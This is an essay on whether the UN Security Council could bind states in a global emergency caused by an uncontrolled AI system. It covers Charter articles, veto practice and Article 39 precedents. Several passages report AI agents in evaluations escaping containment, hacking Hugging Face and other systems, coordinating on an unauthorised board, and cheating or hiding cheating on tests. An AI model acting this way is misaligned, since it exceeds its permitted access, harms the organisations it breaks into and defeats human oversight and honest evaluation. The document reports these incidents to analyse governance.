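# Could the UN Security Council Act in a Global AI Emergency?

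## What is the Security Council, and how does it make decisions that bind states?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body of 15 states with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can investigate disputes, set up peacekeeping operations, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. It is also the only UN body whose decisions legally bind all member states (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council*). The governments that created it in 1945 were thinking of wars between countries. Some researchers and officials now worry that an AI system could escape its developers' control and cause harm in many countries at once. Because the Council can order all 193 UN members to act, it is a natural place to look for a response. What it could do depends first on the UN Charter, the founding treaty that sets out its powers.

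### Members and votes

Under Article 24 of that treaty, the United Nations Charter, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for maintaining peace and security, to ensure "prompt and effective action", and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state that joins the UN therefore consents in advance to orders whose content it cannot know, from a body on which it may never sit. On peace and security, the General Assembly, where every member has a seat and a vote, can only discuss and recommend.

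China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold five of the 15 seats permanently. The General Assembly fills the other ten by a two-thirds vote, for two-year terms. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Five of them leave at the end of the year, and Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe take over their seats on 1 January 2027, according to News On AIR's *Five countries elected non-permanent members of UN Security Council* (2026). Mishra notes that more than 50 UN members have never served on the Council. Each month a different member holds the presidency, setting the programme of work and chairing the meetings.

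Getting a matter before the Council is fairly easy. Any UN member may bring it a dispute or a situation that could cause international friction (Article 35), and the Secretary-General may raise anything he or she thinks threatens peace and security (Article 99). Article 28 requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so that the Council can meet at short notice. The voting rule in Article 27 makes it harder to get a decision.

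Each member has one vote. On procedural matters, nine votes out of 15 are enough. On everything else the Council needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and this phrase is the source of the veto: if one permanent member votes against a draft resolution, the draft fails, even with the other 14 in favour. (Before 1965 the Council had 11 members and the threshold was seven.)

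A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council has long read the phrase more loosely. In August 1960, it adopted a resolution on the Congo with nine votes in favour while France and Italy abstained. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice as lawful in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). Abstention lets a permanent member show its dislike of a measure without blocking it, and a good deal of Council diplomacy consists of persuading governments to abstain instead of voting no.

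Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members to reach the nine required to pass a resolution. Any seven members can therefore block a draft without a veto by not voting for it. Nine elected members could in principle pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

Article 27 limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under a related provision on regional bodies. The requirement does not apply to Chapter VII, which gives the Council its powers of compulsion, so a permanent member may veto enforcement measures aimed at itself or at a company on its own territory. Vetoes were rare in the years after the Cold War and have become more frequent since the mid-2010s.

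### Chapter VII, article by article

Under Chapter VI of the United Nations Charter, the Council can investigate a situation and recommend a way to settle it. Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51) allows it to go further.

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine that an act of aggression or a breach of the peace has occurred, or that something threatens the peace. It can then make recommendations or decide on measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, argued in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that such determinations are political rather than strictly legal, which leaves the Council wide latitude. A determination also matters because Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within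 the domestic jurisdiction of any state". States could object that this covers the regulation of their own technology companies, as it would seem to, but Article 2(7) exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which the Council can take once it has made an Article 39 determination.

Under Article 40, before the Council decides how to respond to a situation, it may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse. The classic example is a ceasefire. These measures do not prejudge the parties' rights or claims, but the Council must take account of any failure to comply.

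Under Article 41 the Council may decide on measures that do not involve armed force, such as breaking off economic or diplomatic relations and cutting "rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which some lawyers read as including the internet. The list is open-ended, and most UN sanctions are imposed under this article. If the Council considers that such measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces. The Council therefore does not have to try sanctions first.

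The case of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony where a white-minority regime declared independence in 1965, shows how the steps work together. In April 1966 the Council gave a limited authorisation to use force to stop oil from reaching the territory through Mozambique. In December it imposed a wide range of sanctions, stating that it was acting under Articles 39 and 41. Naming those two articles ruled out force as a means of carrying out the sanctions, so members who feared a slide towards war could support the text. Drafters have done the same since, for instance in the 2006 to 2008 resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme.

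Under Article 48, the Council decides whether all UN members or only some of them must carry out a decision. Those members must act both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Under Article 103, which is outside Chapter VII, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail when they conflict with its obligations under other treaties. A government that had promised in a trade agreement to keep supplying certain goods would still have to comply with a Council embargo on them.

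### Telling an order from an appeal

A text that the Council adopts can be stern in tone and still bind nobody. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), an earlier study by Security Council Report and the fullest guide to the subject, describes a drafting practice that some members have promoted to avoid doubt. Under this practice, a resolution meant to bind should contain an Article 39 determination, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in the paragraphs that impose obligations.

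The Council's early resolutions never mentioned Chapter VII, and the phrase first appeared in an adopted text in 1968, again on Southern Rhodesia. It has since become common. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) counted 10 resolutions out of 37 under Chapter VII in 1990, and 32 out of 53 that referred to it in 2012. These figures are a poor measure of how many orders the Council gave, because a resolution under Chapter VII usually mixes binding paragraphs with others that only encourage. The verb that begins each paragraph is a better guide to whether it is binding. Security Council Report discusses the examples below, among others.

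| Wording | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "decides" | Binding | Resolution 1701 (2006): an arms embargo covering Lebanon |
| "demands", "requires" | Binding where the context shows that intention | Resolution 1695 (2006): North Korea to suspend its ballistic missile activities |
| "calls upon", "endorses" | Unclear from the words alone | Resolution 1803 (2008): states to inspect cargoes to and from Iran, a paragraph generally read as optional |
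| "urges", "invites" | Not binding | Resolution 1782 (2007): parties in Côte d'Ivoire to cooperate more actively with UN sanctions experts |

When a resolution's wording is unclear, the test comes from the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion. The Court considered the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that might help. Only the Council itself can definitively settle what a resolution means.

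There is a deeper disagreement over whether the Council can bind states without using Chapter VII at all. The Court thought it could. It reasoned that Article 25 refers to the Council's "decisions" without limiting them to any chapter, and that the article would be superfluous if only enforcement measures were binding, since Articles 48 and 49 already make those measures binding. France and the United Kingdom rejected this reasoning in 1971 and insisted on an Article 39 determination, although both had taken a broader view of the Council's powers in earlier disputes. The Court's reading seems better, but a government that must freeze an account or shut down a business within days needs a legal basis that its own courts will not question, and an explicit reference to Chapter VII provides one. In an emergency, the full formula would be worth the extra negotiation if the members could agree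 on it.

The Council adopts resolutions by vote in a public meeting. It also issues presidential statements and press statements. According to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*, both require consensus, and the Council's president reads a presidential statement in a public meeting and a press statement to journalists. A press statement is not a decision of the Council, because members agree on it in informal consultations, which do not count as meetings.

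Specialists disagree about whether presidential statements can bind states. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard work on Council procedure, hold that a statement's legal force depends on its content, not its format. Their *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (2016) lists several examples, including one from January 2015 that "demands" that the armed group Boko Haram disarm. In 2008, Security Council Report had found no presidential statement that members clearly intended to be binding. Both accounts agree that the Council puts most or all of its orders in resolutions, so a government that didn't want to comply could more easily find a reason to disregard a statement than a resolution. A statement also doesn't avoid the veto, because it requires consensus, and any of the 15 members can block it, including the ten that have no veto over resolutions.

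A binding decision applies to every branch of a state's government, including its legislature and courts. It is less certain whether a decision can bind anyone other than states. In 1993, when the Angolan rebel movement UNITA defied the Council's demands, the Council imposed an arms and petroleum embargo on it, which required UN members to stop the sales. Security Council Report found no consensus on whether the demands had bound UNITA itself. It is similarly uncertain whether the Council can bind a private company directly, so its surest way to reach one is to order the states with authority over the company to make it comply.

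### An uncontrolled AI system

An uncontrolled AI system means one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses this definition for "loss of control". AI that criminals or armies direct can do great damage, but it doesn't meet the definition, even if they stole it, because somebody still controls it. A chatbot that misbehaves until its developer switches it off doesn't meet it either, because regaining control was easy.

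Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same definition and builds on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery. If recovery is possible but costly, governments need a plan to contain the system and then remove it, whereas if it is impossible, only preparations made beforehand could have helped. Once control is lost, the Council could therefore give useful orders only in cases where recovery is still possible.

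The field has not settled on one definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases in which people hand over control gradually. This wording may be closer to what diplomats would face in the first days of a crisis, when they could see that nobody had a solution but did not yet know what sacrifices one would require.

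Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. The Singapore document describes AI systems that already use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and distinguishes this from evidence that they could escape control altogether. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but recommends that governments keep watching for the abilities that would make them possible. Even an improbable event can deserve a legal answer in advance, particularly if there would be little time to work one out.

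The running case is a hypothetical emergency of this kind. A US company has built AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of them are now running outside its control on computers in several countries, including China. Hospitals in some of these countries have had to turn patients away, and payments fail for hours at a time. As far as anyone can tell, no government ordered the disruption and nobody is directing it. The company wants to stop the agents but cannot do so alone, because many of the computers belong to other people and are in places where neither the company nor the US government has authority.

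## What has the Council said and done about AI so far?

The Security Council has been discussing AI since July 2023 and has produced almost only speeches. These are still worth reading closely because, over three years, the discussion has moved from AI in general to the danger of losing control of it, and all five permanent members have put positions on the record.

### From the first meeting to the summer of 2026

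The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI during its presidency in July 2023, with its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, in the chair. Cleverly said that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China compared AI to a "runaway horse" that states had to keep in check, while the United States was concerned that it could be used for censorship and repression.

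The Council also heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, who said that members could not trust the few companies leading AI development to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood. Clark thought the most useful immediate step was to develop ways of testing AI systems for their capabilities, possible misuses and safety flaws (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). Heads of AI companies made much the same request to the Council three years later.

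The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, which dealt more directly with armed conflict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was outpacing people's ability to govern it and threatening human control over weapons, and he asked states to set up "international guard-rails" quickly. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* records that some speakers wanted a UN framework to keep rules from fragmenting, while Russia warned against imposing rules led by the West. This disagreement over who should write the rules has continued.

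Between the formal meetings, members held informal ones under the "Arria formula", which lets any member invite colleagues and outside experts to talk without convening the Council. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two on AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organised one on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

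South Korea then made AI the main event of its Council presidency in September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chaired an open debate, in which UN members outside the Council can also speak. The briefers were Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, as Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced. The United Nations' recording, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), runs just over three hours.

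According to the United Nations summary, Bengio raised loss of control with the Council there, but only as one item on a list that also included the malicious use of AI (in biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation) and an excessive concentration of economic, political or military power. The British speaker, David Lammy, went further than Cleverly had in 2023, telling the Council in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that "superintelligence is on the horizon", meaning AI that far surpasses people.

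None of these three formal meetings produced a resolution. In December 2025 four members issued a joint statement on AI, and on 2 September 2026 members held an informal dialogue. Because these were not acts of the Council, they could not bind other states. The next formal meeting on AI came three weeks later, and by then members had actual incidents to discuss.

### The incidents behind the September meeting

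On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models. The incident lasted until 13 July. In its timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over the five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

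The agents were taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation of what its models can do. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, later wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that they broke in to steal the answers. But METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the case in August, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Around 1,200 of the agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 joined the attack.

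In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, to give all countries the same evidence to work from. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, just as the Assembly's 2026 session opened, the panel published its own account of how the agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated with one another and hacked the platform. Members who came to the Council that week therefore did not have to rely on OpenAI's version.

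The break-in resembles the running case in that the agents acted outside the limits their developer had set and did harm on someone else's computers. But it was over within five days, which suggests that regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The Hugging Face agents were therefore not an uncontrolled AI system under the definition used here. The break-in is better evidence that agents can escape a test environment and work together than that people would be unable to stop them afterwards.

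OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an earlier incident in May, at RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. According to Barrot, several versions of Claude that were supposed to have no internet access entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities. On 23 September, as the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics.

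Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. This caution is fair and matters for the Council, because several of these cases became known through the companies whose models caused them.

### The ministerial meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its Council presidency in September 2026 to call a ministerial briefing, which Barrot chaired. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The briefing took place during the week when heads of state and government gather for the General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches to the Assembly that year, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

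Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman came to New York, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video. Barrot later wrote that he had decided to "summon" (*convoquer*) the company heads, but they spoke by invitation.

Bengio gave the bluntest account of the summer, saying that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating, and in doing so "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it. The companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down as they would like, but Bengio thinks they can slow down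 anyway.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Bengio as telling the Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. This wording is close to that of Article 39, but it has no legal effect when a briefer uses it.

The four briefers agreed most on incident reporting. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one. Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed that states notify one another of incidents significant to global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure, and suggested requiring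 companies to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out these proposals in the most detail.

Altman and Amodei also asked for common international standards for testing frontier AI. Altman wanted them to cover how to measure capabilities and assess risks. Amodei wanted tests for loss of control and misuse, and a way for states to verify each other's commitments. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

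The briefers disagreed more about how far to restrain AI companies. Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, and that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Delangue thought the greatest danger was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and proposed more open-source AI, whose components anyone can inspect and use. Delangue also warned the Council against letting science-fiction imagery drive its decisions. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, had earlier compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

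Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, interpreted Altman and Amodei as asking states to set real controls on AI through the Council. The specific proposals that Xinhua lists are more limited. Nearly all are standing arrangements, such as definitions, test standards and notification systems, that governments would negotiate before an emergency. A state could join any of them without the Council using Chapter VII. They would give the Council better information in a crisis like the running case, but the Council would still have to decide what to order.

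### Where the five permanent members stand

France has made the fullest case that AI belongs before the Council, using two arguments. At the meeting, it argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This ties AI to dangers the Council already recognises, and it is probably the easier argument for other governments to accept. However, it is about people misusing AI, so it does not cover a case in which nobody is directing the system.

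Barrot made the second argument in his article of 30 October. He wrote that the summer's incidents show that AI models can act outside the framework their designers intended, and that they are a real threat when they do. France therefore judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. This argument covers an uncontrolled AI system, but it supports a smaller step than a binding decision. Barrot was explaining why France had called a meeting, and the Council can discuss a situation long before it is ready to call it a threat to the peace.

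Barrot told the Council that the development of AI capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. France wants states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the present to the start of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a technology to benefit from it and avoid its worst consequences.

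The United Kingdom shares much of this alarm. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the company heads "are telling us in stark terms" that the world cannot leave it to them to prevent a disaster, and that they are right. He said governments must make sure that AI is safe and that the companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against AI accidents. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain first brought AI to the Council, but it now seems to be looking elsewhere for the rules. It plans to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027.

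The United States drew the opposite conclusion from the warnings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. Kratsios had already said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at an AI summit in New Delhi in February, where he argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold the technology back, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The day before the Council met, President Trump repeated that the United States would reject efforts to control AI.

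This clearly rejects standing international rules. Kratsios did not address a single emergency in the remarks the Associated Press reported, so the US position on that is less clear. Washington does not object to all cooperation on AI, since it was then discussing with China a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

China speaks of the UN much more warmly and wants it to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. At the 2025 debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on the subject and pointed to President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). In September 2026 the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, gave the Council a more detailed statement, which Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) summarises.

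In a passage that comes close to the running case, Fu asked states to keep improving their regulation, emergency response and mechanisms for cross-border cooperation, to deal with risks that arise within AI as well as those that follow from its use. Fu also called on states to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and said that humans must keep the final decision over its military applications.

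Much of the rest was about access and sovereignty. Fu said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and criticised exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to take sides. This reads as a complaint about US technology policy, though the summary names no country. China supports a strong role for the UN in general terms, but it is also building its own institution. Fu promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China initiated and describes as the first intergovernmental body for AI.

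Russia's position is the least well documented. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) give the remarks of Russia's deputy ambassador in a single sentence. The deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI means first of all ensuring human control over what it does, but that states should decide on such controls at national level. Any international dialogue should be inclusive, proceed by consensus and take place between governments. This fits Russia's warning in 2024 against Western-led rules. It is also close to the position of the United States, which likewise wants states to make their own decisions about AI.

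All five governments accept that AI carries risks, and several describe human control in almost the same words. They disagree about whether an international body should have any authority over AI. These positions may not predict how they would vote in an emergency, because a government can reject permanent rules and still want help with a crisis on its own territory.

### Since September

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres, who in September had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and safeguards to match those risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing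 AI risk, with independent oversight, and said that accountability must extend to the companies that build the systems. He pointed to two bodies outside the Council for this work: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in which every country has a voice.

Fu Cong, speaking again for China, said states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and should not use a technological advantage to violate other countries' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) presents this as part of a defence of every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes. Fu was probably criticising US policy again, but a government could later make a similar argument against a broad reading of "threat to the peace".

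The main press accounts of the September meeting, by Borenstein and Peltz and by Xinhua, mention no draft resolution, vote, call for an Article 39 determination on AI or other proposal for Council action. Xinhua's reports on the November debate likewise describe speeches. A member may have tried out a text in private, as governments often do before they commit themselves. Barrot, who had more reason than most to claim a result, described the September meeting as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but was irreversible.

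## Could an uncontrolled AI system count as a "threat to the peace"?

The Council has never made an Article 39 determination about AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists this among five gaps in the Council's readiness and calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". The existing law comes from eight decades of Council practice and a few court decisions about wars and bombings.

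### Why the Charter has no definition

The Charter's drafters deliberately left the terms of Article 39 undefined. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where governments negotiated the Charter, some delegations wanted to list the acts that would count as aggression. The conference chose instead to let the Council judge each case, partly because it expected new techniques of warfare to make any list incomplete, and partly because it feared a list would push the Council into acting automatically.

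Wilson, in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, counts only four situations that the Council has called a "breach of the peace", all of them wars between states: Korea (1950), the Falkland Islands (1982), Iran and Iraq (1987) and Kuwait (1990). The Council has treated nearly everything else as a "threat to the peace", so the meaning of that phrase has broadened as its agenda has grown. Wilson points out that Article 39 does not require an armed attack, a military threat, or even a dispute between or within states.

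Al-Jbori (2026) argues in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* that the Council's power to define a threat has become inseparable in practice from the interests of the five states that can veto the finding.

### How practice widened

The Council had moved beyond wars between states by the early 1960s, when it took up the civil war in the Congo. In 1966 it called the situation in Southern Rhodesia, which was under minority rule, a threat to the peace, although the dispute was over who should govern a single territory. In 1977 it imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in Resolution 418. The resolution referred to the South African government's policies and acts, but it identified the country's acquisition of arms as the threat, not apartheid itself. Governments that would have opposed a general rule about racist regimes could still vote for a finding about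 weapons.

After the Cold War, the Council began to treat human suffering as part of a threat to the peace. In December 1992, in Resolution 794 on Somalia, it determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy caused by the conflict" threatened international peace and security, and authorised force to get aid through. According to Wilson, the Council has since also found threats in human rights abuses and the overthrow of elected governments.

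The broadest language dates from 31 January 1992, when the Council first met at the level of heads of state and government. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992) records the members' agreement that the absence of war between states does not in itself ensure peace, and that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. Technology is not one of the four fields, but the hospital closures and stopped payments in the running case would fall within at least two of them.

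Anyone arguing that an uncontrolled AI system can threaten the peace would probably quote this passage, but it carries less legal weight than its wording suggests. The members were not acting under Chapter VII and imposed no measures. In the next sentence, they assigned the task of solving these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". By contrast, when they also called the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat, they committed themselves to preventing the spread of the related technology. The Council has since found it hard to act on the ecological part of the statement. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's conflict prevention work.

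The Council began treating terrorism as a threat to the peace two months after the statement, in the Lockerbie affair described below. Later, in Resolutions 1373 and 1540, it treated terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as threats wherever they occur. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* calls these "potential or generic threats" and distinguishes them from situations in particular countries. In 2014 the Council also treated the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa as a threat to the peace.

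In most of these resolutions, the Council named something fairly concrete as the threat, such as a government's purchase of arms, the scale of a famine or the extent of an epidemic. The drafters of an AI resolution would have good reason to do the same, because a resolution that named "the spread of the disruption" as the threat would be easier to defend and vote for than one that named "artificial intelligence".

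### How far the Council's discretion goes

In 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Its first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court. The appeals judges rejected this argument in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39 but is still bound by the UN Charter, the treaty that created it. They thought an act of aggression was better suited to a legal test, while a threat to the peace was "more of a political concept", but held that a determination of such a threat must at least stay within the Charter's Purposes and Principles.

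The judges did not need to say where those limits lie, and they did not. The former Yugoslavia was at war, and the judges said that even a purely internal war is a threat to the peace under the Council's "settled practice" and the "common understanding" of UN members. They cited the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. Tadić had also stopped contesting the determination by the time of the appeal. The decision therefore gives little guidance on threats that don't involve armed conflict.

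Their method is still informative. They looked at what the Council had done before and what other governments had accepted, but no such record exists for AI. A determination in the running case would extend the Council's practice, and its standing would depend partly on whether other governments accepted it. De la Serna Galván argues that the Council must interpret "threat to the peace" in Article 39 according to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and the Charter's purposes and principles. The Vienna rules start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and also take account of later practice. In ordinary usage, a threat need not come from a person, since a flood can threaten a town.

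The Lockerbie case shows that a court may give a state little protection once the Council has determined that a threat to the peace exists. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. Three years later Scotland's chief prosecutor charged two Libyans, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender them. Libya argued that the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aviation, allowed it to deal with the suspects itself. On 3 March 1992 it took the United Kingdom to the International Court of Justice.

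The hearings closed on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 748, in which it determined that Libya's failure to show "by concrete actions its renunciation of terrorism" and to respond fully to earlier requests was a threat to international peace and security. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered Libya to comply.

In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), Libya told the International Court of Justice that the Security Council's use of its power to characterise the situation was a pretext for avoiding the Montreal Convention. The judges declined by eleven votes to five to order any interim protection for Libya. They reasoned that, on first impression, Resolution 748 bound both parties under Article 25 of the UN Charter and prevailed over the Montreal Convention under Article 103. The Court left the resolution's definitive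 legal effect for later but never settled it, because the parties agreed to end the case in 2003.

By 1992 the bombing was more than three years old, and the Council identified the threat largely as a government's refusal to do certain things. In the running case, if a government would not let anyone shut down the computers on its territory that were running the agents, the Council could likewise name that refusal as the threat. A government that disagreed would have trouble stopping the resolution in court, at least in the first weeks, when action might matter most in an AI emergency.

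Articles 1 and 2 of the Charter set out the Purposes and Principles, which include the sovereign equality of states, good faith and the peaceful settlement of disputes. They are too general to limit the Council much. Wilson thinks only an extreme determination would exceed the Council's powers. One possible example is a resolution that declared a rival country's whole AI industry a threat when nobody had lost control of any system, since that would look like the pretext Libya complained of. A finding that AI agents shutting down hospitals were a threat to the peace would be well within the Council's powers.

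Tadić also relied on Article 2(7), arguing that the tribunal invaded Bosnia's domestic jurisdiction. The judges replied that the article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and that the Council's job includes domestic matters that may affect international peace and security. Bosnia's acceptance of the tribunal's authority also supported their position, as did that of Germany, where Tadić was living when police arrested him.

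The ICTY judges considered that the exemption from Article 2(7) does not cover provisional measures under Article 40, because these are not enforcement measures. They also noted great controversy over whether provisional measures are binding. This gap could matter in an emergency if the Council wanted a government to isolate a data centre and preserve its records while members decided what to do next. Article 40 looks like the natural basis for such a temporary measure, but the government could object that the data centre was a domestic matter. That objection would fail if the Council made an Article 39 determination and gave the order under Article 41.

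### Objections specific to AI

A government that opposed a determination could still argue that AI is too unlike the Council's earlier cases. The running case involves no hostile army, rebel movement or terrorist group. The NYU Center on International Cooperation observes that governments designed the Council to respond to "identifiable actors, attributable conduct" and threats that its members would recognise. According to Security Council Report, UN advisers have raised the possibility of AI systems that nobody could meaningfully attribute to any person, company or state.

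However, Article 39 does not require that anyone be responsible for a threat. Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its main provisions on peace and security depend on effects, whatever the means. The International Court of Justice similarly held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply regardless of the weapons used. The Ebola resolution is one of the few to show that the Council can find a threat that nobody intended. In almost all earlier cases, the harm resulted from somebody's conduct. The lack of a responsible party is a bigger problem when the Council must then decide whom to address. Software cannot comply with a resolution, so the Council would have to direct its orders to states.

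The harm may also lie in the future, but a threat is by definition something that has not fully happened yet, and the Charter has a separate term, "breach of the peace", for when it has. Article 1 makes the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" one of the UN's purposes. The Council called proliferation a threat before anyone had used a smuggled nuclear weapon. Security Council Report adds a practical reason for acting early: the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only once people have deployed it at scale, when they may be harder to contain.

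*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, based on the precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent grave harm. That obligation does not by itself expand what the Council may determine to be a threat to the peace. Article 39 requires the Council to determine "the existence" of a threat, so it needs to point to something that exists now, such as agents already running on computers that their developer cannot reach. A forecast that next year's models might escape is a much weaker basis for that determination.

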